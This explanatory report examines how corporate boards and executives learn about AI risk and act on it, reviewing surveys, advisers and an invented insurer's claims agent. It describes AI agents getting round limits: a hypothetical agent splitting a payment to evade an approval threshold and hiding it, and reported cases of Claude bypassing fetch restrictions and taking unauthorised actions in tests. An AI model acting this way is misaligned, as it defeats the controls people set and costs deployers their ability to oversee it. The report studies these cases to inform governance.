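# How corporate executives and boards learn about AI risk and what they do with it

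## How companies govern risk, and what counts as AI risk

A company's executives and directors decide which AI systems the company buys or builds, how much those systems may do without a person checking, and when to switch them off. Few of them trained in AI. They hear about its risks from their own staff, vendors (the companies that sell AI models and products), consultants, lawyers and the press, and a warning may pass through several people before it reaches anyone who can act on it. Some warnings concern kinds of loss that companies have long experience handling, such as a chatbot that quotes customers the wrong price. Others concern AI systems that work against the people in charge of them, or harm on the scale of a pandemic. It is unclear whether these more serious warnings ever change a decision, and answering that requires some knowledge of how companies handle risk in general.

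### Board and management

A company's management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, chooses products, hires staff and signs contracts. The board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves strategy and the largest spending, and checks management's performance. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, publishes principles of corporate governance that many countries use as a model. Under these principles, the board also decides how much risk of each type the company will accept and oversees the system management uses to find and handle risks. US corporate law adds a duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to respond to its warnings. A board would therefore normally leave the choice of an AI product to management and ask who checked the product, what could go wrong and who is monitoring it.

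Boards hand much of the detailed work to committees, small groups of directors that each cover a subject such as audit, pay or risk, as set out in a charter. Most US listed companies have eight to 12 directors and three to four committees, according to *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Jones, 2025). Many countries require financial companies to have a risk committee; elsewhere, the audit committee often oversees risk as well as the accounts. Committees monitor and advise, but under the OECD's principles the full board remains responsible for decisions. In practice, four directors may spend an hour discussing a warning that the other six see only as one line in the committee's report.

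Companies keep an internal list of their risks, called a risk register. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, describes a typical one. Each row briefly describes something that could happen, rates its likelihood and impact, and gives the planned response, the cost of that response and the name of the owner responsible for the risk. Departments keep their own registers. As these move up the company, staff merge them, put the ratings on a common scale and rank the risks to produce a short list of the most important ones for senior executives and directors. A risk that ranks low in its own department may therefore never reach the board. NIST wrote the guidance for cybersecurity, but the short list also covers legal, financial and other risks.

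### Why directors depend on what others tell them

Most directors do not work at the company. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) reports that the typical US board has ten members and meets eight times a year. Both numbers have barely changed in two decades, while boards have taken on many more subjects. Public-company directors told the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2024) that they spend 242 hours a year on board duties, and *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) puts the figure at more than 300. That is between six and eight weeks of full-time work.

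Directors spend a good part of that time reading. Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* puts the average pack of board papers at the largest companies in its sample at 294 pages, or nearly 600 pages a month with committee papers. Directors spend three to four hours on each pack, but at the firm's figure of 30 pages an hour, reading one should take almost ten. Board Intelligence sells software for preparing board papers, so it benefits from alarm about them, but its figures are plausible. One director told Shapira and colleagues of 800 pages before each meeting at a relatively small S&P 500 company.

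Management selects the information that directors skim. Boards have historically relied on management to define what they receive, according to *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026). In a survey cited by Shapira and colleagues, also from Board Intelligence, 42% of directors said that managers' briefing notes were not up-front enough about bad news. Chief executives also strongly influence the agenda, according to *Are boards of directors incompetent?*, a summary of the research by Esade, a business school. The agenda has room for only a few subjects. "I may have 10 issues. I'm going to pick my top three," one director told Shapira and colleagues, who found that boards favour subjects that the law requires or that are easy to measure. They report that generative AI does get onto the agenda, because it forces companies to rethink their business. But boards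 that discuss AI strategy may not make time for AI risk, and their preference for measurable subjects favours data leaks over an AI system's hidden tendencies, most of which a company can't measure.

Even directors who know the business well can miss a crisis. Sharpe (2013), in *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom*, recounts how Howard Schultz, who had built up and run Starbucks, missed a strategic crisis there while chairing its board. "I should have known more," he said afterwards. Boivie and colleagues (2016), in *Are boards designed to fail?*, doubt that directors are well placed to monitor management at all. Their review of almost 300 research articles identified ten barriers to effective oversight, as they explain in FM Magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight*. The OECD's remedy is to let directors bypass the chief executive, with direct access to the head of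 risk and the internal auditor, and outside advice at the company's expense.

### An invented insurer

In this invented example, a home and car insurer is considering an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, changing files or making payments. The agent would read each claim, compare it with the policy, ask the customer for missing documents and send the money. Management wants to start on 1 March and let the agent settle any claim up to $2,000 without human involvement. A claims handler would have to approve larger claims. The insurer would be the deployer, the company that puts the system to use. A vendor would supply the agent, using a model from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The insurer would therefore control what the agent can access, but not how the developer trained the model.

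Real insurers are already close to this. The German insurer Allianz requires human approval for some automated claims but not others. In one project, seven AI agents handle simple claims and a person makes the final payout decision, according to Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that in its German pet insurance, software processed 49.7% of claims in 2025 with no person involved and passed uncertain ones to staff. Many insurance AI systems can trigger payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants* (2026). Allianz is also developing claims agents with Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models.

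### Three groups of AI risk

Ordinary business risk covers wrong outputs, data leaks, lawsuits and wasted spending. Suppose the invented insurer's AI agent misreads an exclusion for flood damage and pays several hundred claims that it should have refused. The insurer loses money, perhaps faster than it would have through an employee's mistake, but it has always dealt with wrongly paid claims and has auditors, reserves and a complaints desk to handle them.

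Misalignment is an AI system acting against the goals or values of its designers or users. Suppose an insurer's AI agent is told to close claims within a day and receives one for $3,600, which needs a person's approval. The claims handler is on holiday, so the agent sends two payments of $1,800, each below the approval limit. It has processed the limit correctly and found a way around it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) studies company disclosures using a list of 24 AI risks, which has separate entries for misalignment and for systems that fail to perform reliably. The distinction is useful because improving an agent's performance makes it more reliable but may also help it find more ways around a limit. Researchers at Anthropic describe more troubling forms of misalignment in case studies of AI agents, including altering records and hiding a code change. The insurer would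 have a much bigger problem if its agent also edited the claim file to make the two payments look unrelated, even though the amount paid would be the same.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. Saeri and colleagues give more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of the threshold. For instance, criminals could use a highly capable model to disable payment systems across several countries. The invented insurer's claims agent is very unlikely to cause such a catastrophe. The insurer is connected only indirectly, because it is a customer of the developer whose models might cause one and it may have sold policies to the victims.

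Risk registers work badly for catastrophic risk. NIST's method ranks risks by exposure, which is likelihood multiplied by impact. NIST's definition of cybersecurity risk includes harm to other organisations and to the nation, but its account of how boards weigh risks refers to the enterprise's own mission, finances and reputation. As a hypothetical example, if the insurer expects a 90% chance of losing $200,000 to wrong payments, the exposure is $180,000. Suppose someone also guesses that there is a one in 100,000 chance of the agent contributing to a $100 billion disaster. An insurer worth $2 billion cannot lose more than $2 billion, so its exposure is $20,000 and the disaster ranks below the wrong payments. If the register counted everyone's losses, the exposure would be $1 million and the disaster would rank first. The guess is also hard to make well, because many AI risks, as Saeri and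 colleagues point out, have not yet materialised, so there are no past frequencies to base it on.

The groups overlap because each is based on a different property of the risk. "Misalignment" refers to its cause, "catastrophic" refers to its size, and "ordinary" means roughly that the company already knows what to do about the loss. A misaligned AI system can therefore cause an ordinary loss.

This happens in real cases too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-page fetching tool, and working around restrictions on real websites to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company found minimal real-world impact. An IT department could reasonably log the link shorteners as a gap in a filter, fix the filter and close the ticket. Anthropic published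 the cases as part of its reporting on model behaviour and alignment, saying it wanted to be open about what its models do. Treating them as an alignment issue is also reasonable, since a model that works around one restriction may well work around others.

A more serious set of incidents also involved both human error and the models' own behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that an outside company's misconfigured test environment gave a model internet access during cybersecurity tests in which Claude models ran without their usual safeguards. The misconfiguration was a human mistake, but Anthropic also judged the models' actions misaligned. It considered the misalignment narrow in scope because the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed what they had done. When Anthropic's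 researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, so correcting the settings would not have removed that behaviour.

The label a deployer gives an incident affects how it responds, even if both labels would lead to the same exposure rating. If the hypothetical insurer files the split payment under operating faults, the owner is probably the head of claims, the response is a rule against paired payments, and people stop looking at the entry once the rule works. If it files the event under misalignment, someone has to ask the vendor why the agent did it and what else it might get around.

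### From a warning to a decision

A concern about AI can go through four stages inside a company: someone in charge hears it, the board or management discusses it, someone records it as a risk, and it changes a decision. These stages don't always happen in this order. For example, an engineer can revoke an AI agent's access in an afternoon, and the board may learn of it months later or never.

The evidence that a concern was *heard* is a document or briefing that raised it and reached a particular executive or director. This standard is low, because a paragraph on page 240 of a board pack meets it even if no director read that far. Given how little time directors spend on each pack, a director's question about that paragraph is far better evidence.

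The best evidence that a board *discussed* a risk is an agenda item and minutes that record what people asked and what management answered. Outsiders rarely see minutes, so they mostly depend on interviews, surveys and court cases, where people may remember more discussion than took place. Some discussion also goes unrecorded because directors talk on calls between meetings, where, as Shapira and colleagues note, nobody takes minutes.

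*Written down* means recorded in the risk register with an owner, a rating and a response, or described in a policy or a public report. Outsiders can see only what is public, and that is a poor guide to the rest. Saeri and colleagues warn that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose a risk and do little about it.

A concern has *changed a decision* only if a purchase, a permission, a limit or a date differs because of it. At the invented insurer, that could mean a different vendor, an agent that can prepare payments but not send them, a ceiling of $500 instead of $2,000, or a start in June. A new committee or training course would not count unless it changed one of those four things. The evidence has to show what the company planned before, what it did afterwards, and why. The reason is the hardest of these to establish. Suppose the insurer cuts the ceiling to $500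 in the week after its security chief warns about split payments. The warning may not have caused the cut if the finance department had asked for the same one to save cash.

Anthropic appears to have changed its practices in response to a concern about risk in two cases. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company changed permissions by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations after the incidents on real websites. Anthropic also changed its schedule by pausing some training after the unauthorised actions that Axios describes. In both cases, the evidence that the concern led to the change comes largely from Anthropic itself. Both cases also involve how a developer tests and trains its models, so they are weak evidence of what companies that buy models do.

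A board can leave a decision unchanged without being negligent. The insurer's board might hear the warning about split payments, question the vendor for an hour, record the risk and keep the $2,000 ceiling because the possible loss is small and staff can reverse a payment. The concern would have passed through three of the four stages, and the board may well have been right to keep the ceiling.

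## Where executives and directors get their information

Few researchers have asked executives or directors directly where they learn about AI, let alone where they learn about its risks. YouGov, a polling company, did ask people who run small and medium-sized businesses in the UK, and 57% named online news. Surveys of bigger companies address the question indirectly, by covering what a board did to educate itself, which reports directors find useful, or what a technology buyer consulted before a purchase. The answers suggest that directors learn about AI mainly from their own management, and management learns from many outside firms, most of which have something to sell.

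### Management comes first

The best evidence on boards is in Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026). In March and April 2026, the audit and consulting firm surveyed members of the Society for Corporate Governance, mostly company secretaries and in-house lawyers, about what their boards had done in the past six months to become more competent in AI. Among the 69 who answered for public companies, 77% reported management briefings or education sessions during meetings, 39% reported courses that directors took outside meetings, and 26% reported presentations by outside experts. 14% said their boards had considered AI expertise when recruiting directors, and one in ten said their boards had taken no specific steps.

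The sample of 69 is small, and Deloitte sells advice to boards. Still, chance can't explain the gap between 77% and 14%, though it could explain some of the narrower ones. For example, 44% of large companies (16 companies) reported outside courses, compared with 25% of medium-sized ones (six companies).

The respondents' role is a bigger problem than their number. A company secretary arranges the board's meetings and so knows about every briefing, but may not know that a director spent a weekend reading about AI agents. The figure for management briefings is therefore fairly reliable, but the figure for outside education is probably too low.

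Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 200 directors of US public companies. The magazine ran the survey in autumn 2025 with the research arm of Diligent, a company that sells board software. Directors picked up to two sources that they found most valuable on compliance: 58% chose management reports, 56% reports from internal audit or the risk committee, 39% external advisers, 28% the expertise of independent directors, and 13% regulators and industry associations. The question was about compliance in general, so it is only indirect evidence on AI, although half of the directors expected AI and technology rules to be among the compliance subjects needing most attention in 2026.

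Neither survey listed system cards as an answer. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and known risks, and one of the few places where a company can read about misalignment in the model it is about to use. In both surveys, no more than 3% of respondents chose "other", which is weak evidence that few directors read system cards themselves, though a management briefing could include one.

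Executives also teach each other. Sathish Muthukrishnan, who heads information, data and digital at Ally Financial, planned a day of AI training for the company's executive committee, according to CIO Dive, a news site for technology chiefs. Other executives' knowledge of AI may therefore depend a good deal on what one technology chief has read.

### Consultancies, audit firms and law firms

Consultancies and audit firms first reach executives and directors through free material. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) is a typical example. Protiviti, a consultancy, and BoardProspects, a recruitment site for directors, surveyed 772 directors and executives in late 2025. They announced the results in a press release and offered the full report and a one-hour webinar for free. Protiviti presumably hopes that some readers will become clients.

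Executives say they value "thought leadership", the trade's name for articles and reports that firms publish to show their expertise. According to a press release from the Global Thought Leadership Institute, which promotes such material, 97% of executives say it helps them make better decisions (Business Wire, 2026). That figure doesn't reveal much, because almost everyone said yes. A more useful finding from the same survey is that 69% are less willing to engage with AI-generated material.

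Hired advice costs much more, and fewer companies seem to use it. Among the small UK businesses in YouGov's survey, 13% already used outside consultants and 26% were likely to. Even at large companies, only about a quarter of Deloitte's respondents had seen an outside expert present to the board on AI in the past six months. When Corporate Board Member asked directors how they would improve their board's oversight, 45% wanted more contact with outside experts on specific issues and risks.

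Law firms publish free blogs and client notes, and charge for advice on a company's own situation. Surveys usually group law firms with other "external advisers", so there is no separate figure for how many boards learn about AI from their lawyers. The blogs don't always contain legal analysis. *Board Effectiveness Requires Shared Accountability With Management*, from the US law firm Cooley, lists seven points from a survey by PwC, an audit and consulting firm, so a director who reads both gets PwC's findings twice. Governance blogs also suggest questions for boards to ask. *Global Corporate Governance Trends for 2026* (2026), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, includes the question of whether a board spends enough on education and outside expertise for its AI discussions to be "valuable, not merely symbolic".

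### Analysts, vendors and other customers

Industry analysts such as Gartner and IDC study technology products and markets, and sell their research to customers including the executives who choose a company's software. Verdantix, a smaller analyst firm, sells its study of AI budgets and preferences, *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026), by subscription or as a single purchase. Executives who don't want to pay can often get analyst research from a vendor instead. The software company Wolters Kluwer, for instance, offers the previous edition, *Global Corporate Survey 2025* (2026), for download on its website, but vendors have little reason to share reports that make them look bad.

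Technology buyers seem to use analysts but not to trust them fully. IDC's *Every Vendor Claims 'AI Innovation' and 'Proven Outcomes'… Buyers Are Overwhelmed* reports that 56% of buyers name industry experts and analysts as a top source while evaluating products, and 60% do so at the point of purchase. In Gartner's *How much trust do you place in traditional market research firms/analysts*, an online poll of its own community, 8% of 662 participants trusted analysts completely on major software purchases and 75% trusted them somewhat. Most of these respondents buy technology, and directors probably see analysts' work only when management cites it.

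Vendors reach buyers through sales staff, demonstrations and free trials. Gartner (2026) surveyed 645 business buyers in August and September 2025 and found that they used an average of seven sources of information for a recent purchase. Forty-five percent used generative AI, mainly to gather information on vendors and products. But 69% preferred to check the AI's answers with a sales representative. At the invented insurer, the head of claims might ask a chatbot whether a claims agent stays within payment limits, then ask the vendor's sales representative whether the chatbot's answer is right.

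Other customers are a more independent source, and buyers can read their opinions free on review sites and forums. TrustRadius, which runs a review site for business technology, surveyed technology buyers in January 2026. According to HG Insights' *Trust more, verify everything* (2026), 74% consulted customer reviews, and the share using review sites rose from 58% to 63% in a year. Demand Gen Report's *TrustRadius* (2026) adds that buyers ranked demonstrations, trials, their own experience and user reviews among the most influential sources. *B2B Buyers Trust Peers Over AI Chatbots, Report Finds* (2026) summarises a study of 1,200 US business decision-makers by the discussion site Reddit and the polling firm SurveyMonkey, in which 73% trusted peer recommendations more than any other source.

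These results match the sponsors' interests fairly closely. An analyst firm found that buyers rely on analysts, a review site found that they read reviews, and a site where people swap recommendations found that they trust recommendations. Gartner presented its finding about sales representatives at a conference for sales leaders. These findings may all be right, since a single buyer can use seven sources. But the surveys can't show which source matters most, and none of the figures separate questions about an AI system's risks from questions about its price or features.

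### The press, directors' associations and regulators

General news is free or cheap and reaches executives and directors without anyone at the company choosing it for them. YouGov's 57% is the only direct figure for its use, and it comes from small businesses. The evidence for larger companies is indirect. In *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), a survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members by the consultancy BCG, chief executives complain that their boards follow AI headlines, which suggests that directors do get information from the news.

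The trade press is narrower and often costs money. Much of what it prints about boards and AI comes from the consultancies. Compliance Week put two such stories behind its paywall in autumn 2026. *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge* (Hodge, 2026) covers a PwC survey. *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) reports the accounting firm BDO's finding that boards expect their most significant challenge to be keeping pace with AI and other new technology. CIO Dive covered PwC's survey from the year before. A director who sees the same finding in a consultant's slides, a law firm's blog and a trade magazine could mistake them for three independent sources.

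News outlets also carry stories that vendors and consultants have little reason to bring to a board. Axios, for example, covered the unauthorised actions that led Anthropic to pause some training. A director of the invented insurer who read about them could ask management whether the claims agent might do something similar. The press may well be the main way concerns about misalignment reach directors at companies that only buy AI. This is a guess, because the surveys have no question about it.

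Directors' associations offer courses, conferences and publications, usually for a fee. The largest in the US is the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD). In Deloitte's survey, 39% of boards had directors who took outside courses. Some presumably took them through an association, but Deloitte didn't ask who taught the courses. The associations also work with consultancies. NACD's *Boards prioritize strategic execution, technology and people heading into 2026* announces an annual outlook report for directors, with chapters by Deloitte and the accounting firm RSM and a chapter by NACD on five technologies that directors should prepare for.

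Regulators and other public bodies publish free guidance, and in industries such as insurance they also write to companies and inspect them. Only 13% of the directors surveyed by Corporate Board Member chose regulators and industry associations as a most valuable source, even though the question was about compliance. That figure may understate regulators' influence, because their letters often reach the board inside management reports. In 2022–23, the OECD, BCG and the business school INSEAD surveyed companies that used AI. Information and advice were the public services these companies used most, but large companies were less likely to use any public support. The survey mostly predates the spread of chatbots, so it is weak evidence of what boards read now. Government surveys since then have tended to focus on adoption. For example, *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the UK's technology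 department (DSIT), examines how businesses use AI and what stops them from using more, rather than whom they believe about its risks.

### How directors study AI

Many directors think they are learning too little about AI. In PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025) of 638 directors of US public companies, 38% said their board did not receive enough education on AI. Keeping up with AI was the most common top concern about it, named by 43%. Other surveys have found similar results. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 62% of 146 respondents said their board had set aside time for a full discussion of AI, but only 18% said it had set up an AI education plan for directors. Both organizations have a reason to publish such numbers, since PwC sells training and advice to boards and NACD sells courses.

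The 18% in NACD's survey and the 77% in Deloitte's are compatible, because a board can hold a 20-minute briefing without having a plan for what directors should know and when they will learn it. Deloitte also asked several months later, when more boards may have started holding briefings.

Directors still see a gap in their boards' knowledge of AI. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), with about 600 respondents, 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills. Yet 75% of the board members in BCG's survey thought their own understanding of AI matched or exceeded their peers'. Both findings can be true if those peers also know little about AI. Only 8% of the directors Corporate Board Member surveyed said their board had strong AI expertise, the lowest figure for any subject in that survey, and 35% reported a significant gap.

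One remedy is to appoint a director who already understands AI, but boards have been slow to do so. In PwC's 2025 survey, 16% of respondents planned to add AI expertise within a year, while 34% planned to add industry knowledge. In 2026, 27% of directors rated specialised expertise as very important in a new candidate, while 81% gave that rating to fit with the board's culture. This reluctance is partly reasonable, because boards have few seats and each director also has to judge acquisitions, accounts and chief executives. Directors told Corporate Board Member that they doubted whether a specialist without wider business experience would add much. PwC suggests that some boards expect to get the expertise from briefings and advisers instead.

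A drawback of relying on briefings is that the people who teach the board about AI are often the people whose AI projects it has to check. At the invented insurer, the head of claims might spend half an hour explaining AI agents to the directors and then ask them to endorse one. The head of claims knows the insurer's systems far better than a visiting lecturer would, and may be honest. But directors who have learned about agents only from that talk will struggle to ask about what it left out. An outside expert at the meeting would help, as would a director who had taken a course elsewhere.

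### AI chatbots as a source

Directors can also use chatbots such as ChatGPT to find that question. Chatbots are free or cheap, and a director can use one at any hour while reading the board papers, without management present. In OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), which closed in June, 58% of 531 respondents had used ChatGPT for board work, 53% had used Microsoft's Copilot, and 10% had used no AI. Among directors alone, 92% had used AI for board work in the past six months. OnBoard sells board software with built-in AI, which it promotes at the end of the report. The respondents include administrators and directors of nonprofit organisations, so the figures don't describe listed companies in particular.

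Other estimates are lower. Corporate Board Member cites its research with Diligent, in which 66% of directors used AI for board work. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports that 40% of directors use AI in their oversight role, up from 35% a year earlier. Part of the difference is in the wording, since a director who asks ChatGPT to edit the minutes has used AI for board work but might not call it oversight.

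Companies often don't know whether their directors use AI for board work. In Deloitte's survey, 71% of 73 respondents at public companies were unsure whether directors had used AI for tasks related to meetings, and 47% of 87 said their company did not expressly support its use for board work. A recruiter at Korn Ferry told Corporate Board Member about an S&P 500 company that had switched off the AI features in its board software, but directors there can still use ChatGPT on their own phones. OnBoard warns that AI providers may by default train on documents uploaded to consumer accounts, so a director who uses one to summarize board papers could expose confidential information. The warning helps OnBoard sell its product, but boards should still check whether it is correct.

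How directors use chatbots matters more here than how many use them. Among the directors in OnBoard's survey who used AI, 54% used it to summarise board papers and other documents, 40% to research topics or analyse data, and 33% to anticipate questions and prepare responses. Jørgensen argues that AI is starting to close the information gap between boards and executives. Using it for research could help do that, but summaries of management's papers mostly can't. If managers don't mention in their paper on the claims agent that the agent could split a payment to stay under the $2,000 limit, a summary of the paper won't include that either. A director who asks a chatbot how an AI agent might get around a payment limit could well learn about split payments within seconds.

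Some boards already use AI to challenge management's proposals. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall 2026) describes a director at a company that makes many acquisitions who asks an AI system to argue against every deal. An executive at a firm that administers board meetings told Birchall that a director she had known for years had begun asking questions they would never have asked before. Lloyds Banking Group has acknowledged using an AI agent to plan agendas and provide analysis before high-level meetings. The chief executive of Diligent, which sells specialized AI tools for boards, expects such tools to replace some of the outside advisers that boards now hire. These are anecdotes, but the uses they describe are closer to independent checking than an AI summary is.

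How much executives say they trust chatbots varies widely with who runs the survey. *Trust AI or Peers More for Advice* (Shein, 2025) reports a survey by SAP, which sells AI software, in which 74% of executives had more confidence in AI-generated insights than in advice from colleagues or friends. In the Reddit study, only 39% of business decision-makers trusted chatbots. TrustRadius found that 2% of technology buyers always trust AI's answers and 94% check them. PwC and The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed more than 500 executives for *Board effectiveness* (2026), and 99% said boards should use AI for oversight.

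It is unknown whether directors ask chatbots about the dangers of AI itself. OnBoard's research category covers any topic, including tax and takeovers. When OnBoard asked respondents where AI had helped their boards, half named faster preparation of board materials, and only 7% named better risk identification and oversight.

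## How to judge what consultancies, vendors and the press say

Most of the firms and outlets that inform executives and directors about AI have something to sell. Their advice may still be right, but knowing what a source sells helps a reader predict which risks it will describe well and which it has little reason to mention.

### What each source earns

A consultancy benefits most when its free reports convince readers that AI is urgent, that their company is behind and that outside help would fix this. Protiviti, for example, sells AI consulting. Its full report on the survey of 772 directors and executives, *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), lists a shortage of skilled staff among the main obstacles to AI, then calls it "no surprise" that companies increasingly turn to outside providers to fill the gap.

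Audit firms charge for checking things, so they tend to favour risks they can check against a list of controls. EY, an audit and consulting firm, promotes this kind of work on a web page called *Assuring AI*. Law firms charge for advice on liability, so they see AI risk as a source of lawsuits. Vendors charge for licences or use. If the invented insurer's vendor charges for each claim the agent settles alone, it will prefer a payment limit of $2,000 to one of $500.

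News outlets earn money from subscriptions, advertising and sponsors. Frightening stories attract readers, which may lead an outlet to exaggerate a danger, while sponsors usually want to reach potential buyers. NACD's magazine for directors ran an article by Bland, Gurski and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Platform Governance in the Age of AI*, which urges companies to invest in a "modern digital core" of cloud platforms. The consultancy Accenture provided the article, according to a label under the date. EY's *What directors are saying about AI and board service* reports on a private dinner for directors of very large companies, held at an event that EY sponsored.

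Auditors and security firms profit when clients worry about AI risk, while vendors profit when they don't. But hardly anyone earns money by explaining misalignment to an insurer, because the insurer can't retrain the model and most advisers don't offer retraining as a service. So when a briefing leaves out misalignment, that is very weak evidence that the risk is small.

There are also good reasons to listen to these sources. Protiviti has served more than 80% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, so its staff have probably seen far more AI projects succeed and fail than any one director has. Consultancies also publish quickly. EY published advice on a White House agreement about AI two days after its release, while an academic study would have taken months or years. And they write for busy people. BCG labels its guide for chief executives a five-minute read, whereas a system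 card can run to more than 100 pages.

Findings deserve extra trust when they don't suit the firm that publishes them. PwC, which sells AI projects, reports that 56% of chief executives have seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. It also tells boards that lagging behind competitors can be a sensible choice. Protiviti concedes that some companies may have no strategic reason for a large AI programme. By contrast, EY's *How boards can lead in a world remade by AI* (2026) claims that companies can improve efficiency by more than 90% if they rebuild their processes around AI. It gives its source as "EY leaders' experience", without defining efficiency or giving the number of companies, so nobody outside EY can check the claim.

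### Fashions and rankings

Firms with different products often give boards the same advice at the same time. Eric Abrahamson, a management scholar, offered an explanation in *Management Fashion* (1996). Managers have to look rational and up to date to the people who judge them, but they often can't tell which techniques work, so they want techniques that seem efficient and new. Consultancies, business schools, gurus and the business press compete to supply them. They pick a technique, write it up persuasively and spread it. Once most companies have adopted it, it no longer makes managers look up to date, and the suppliers need a new one.

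Abrahamson and Gregory Fairchild later traced this cycle in articles about quality circles, small groups of workers who meet to solve problems in their own department. The articles were emotional and uncritical while quality circles were gaining popularity, and more careful analysis came mostly after their popularity had begun to fall. A fashionable technique can still be useful, but the theory implies that its popularity is poor evidence that it works, and that the most enthusiastic writing will appear just when boards are deciding whether to adopt it.

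One firm's message can reach executives and boards through several outlets. In a January report, EY told boards to take account of "the risk of not moving boldly enough" on AI. The report appeared again in February as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* (2026), and in March the Society for Corporate Governance carried a summary by Morrison (2026), *AI Governance Taking Shape*. Technology chiefs could read the same warning in CIO Dive's coverage of another report from the same EY centre.

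Industry analysts have a different kind of influence, which Neil Pollock and Robin Williams of the University of Edinburgh describe in *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* (2016). Analysts name new categories of product and rank the vendors in each. Gartner's best-known chart, the Magic Quadrant, places vendors by their "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute". Buyers use such charts to draw up shortlists, so vendors adapt their products and presentations to the criteria. As a result, the market comes to look more like the analysts' description of it.

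Analysts sell research to vendors as well as buyers, so some people suspect them of bias. But they also talk to many customers, and an analyst whose forecasts keep failing will lose subscribers. For AI risk, the choice of criteria probably matters more than any favouritism. If a ranking of AI claims agents doesn't assess whether they stay within their limits, vendors have less reason to compete on that, even if every score is fair.

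### Which risks the guidance for boards covers

Four documents that large firms wrote in 2026 for boards, or for executives who deal with them, give some idea of what a well-read director would learn. EY's report has the broadest coverage of ordinary business risk. It lists false outputs, bias, legal liability, wrongful arrests caused by AI errors, and "workslop", which is polished work with little substance. It also warns that companies that stop hiring juniors may run out of experienced staff later. In its chapter on accountability, EY advises companies to look for "unintended behaviors" by having people deliberately attack their AI systems and by hiring outside assessors. These tests could catch an AI agent that handles claims and splits payments to get around a limit. But the chapter doesn't distinguish an agent that makes mistakes from one that works around its instructions, and a tester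 who is looking only for mistakes may never check whether the agent can evade the payment limit.

PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* covers poor data, privacy, reputation, dependence on one vendor and running costs that rise with use. PwC includes a separate chapter on risks and controls, and tells boards to expect management to define when a person must approve, review or override what an agent does. In its example of a customer service department, employees step in when the agent is "wrong or uncertain". That rule works well for most errors, but it may miss an agent that has found a way around a limit, because the agent may have interpreted the task correctly and be confident in its method.

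BCG's *The CEO's Guide to Closing the AI-Knowledge Gap with Your Board* (2026) uses "misalignment" to mean disagreement between a chief executive and the board. BCG's main concern is that directors misjudge how fast AI can create value, and 61% of the chief executives in its survey thought that boards were rushing. The guide doesn't mention loss of control or catastrophic harm, but this is a minor omission in a short article about strategy.

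BCG's advice on educating directors is harder to defend. It suggests that chief executives lead the learning personally instead of delegating it to technology leaders or external experts. This would make boards depend even more on the person whose performance they most need to judge, although a chief executive can explain how AI fits the company's plans. BCG works for chief executives, which may have influenced its advice.

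Protiviti's report mentions false information, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. It doesn't mention misaligned systems or catastrophic harm either, but its proposal that boards track how often AI problems reach them and how serious those problems are would help with both. A board that did this might hear about split payments within a quarter, if someone at the company had recognised them as a problem.

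All four firms write mainly about how to profit from AI, and they treat risk largely as a possible obstacle to that. PwC titles its chapter on risk "Oversee the risks and controls that let AI scale". EY even suggests judging each executive partly on the value they get from AI, for example by launching an AI product. A head of claims whose bonus depended on launching the claims agent would have one more reason to keep quiet about its faults.

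### EY's note on the White House Accord

In autumn 2026, advice for ordinary boards did begin to cover something closer to catastrophic risk. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September, concerns AI far more capable than people. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They promised internal controls and independent audits, among other things. The accord includes no promises from companies that only buy AI, such as an insurer that buys an agent to handle claims.

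EY turned the Accord into advice for a much larger group of companies. On 1 October it published Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues (2026), *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence*, on how companies can build trust in AI through governance, controls, board oversight and independent assurance, the audit trade's term for having an outsider check something and report on it. On 4 November it published a note for directors, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*. The note's stated subject is how boards can strengthen AI governance "through more active oversight". EY files it under assurance services, with audit as the topic, and one of its authors is a partner in risk consulting.

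The Accord is good for firms that sell assurance, because the world's richest AI companies promise in it to hire outside assessors. If ordinary boards start treating those promises as a standard for themselves, the market will grow from six companies to thousands. EY may also sincerely believe that boards should do this. Its January report recommended outside assessments of AI eight months before the Accord existed. This suggests that EY didn't make up the advice to profit from the Accord, but also that the Accord isn't why EY gives it.

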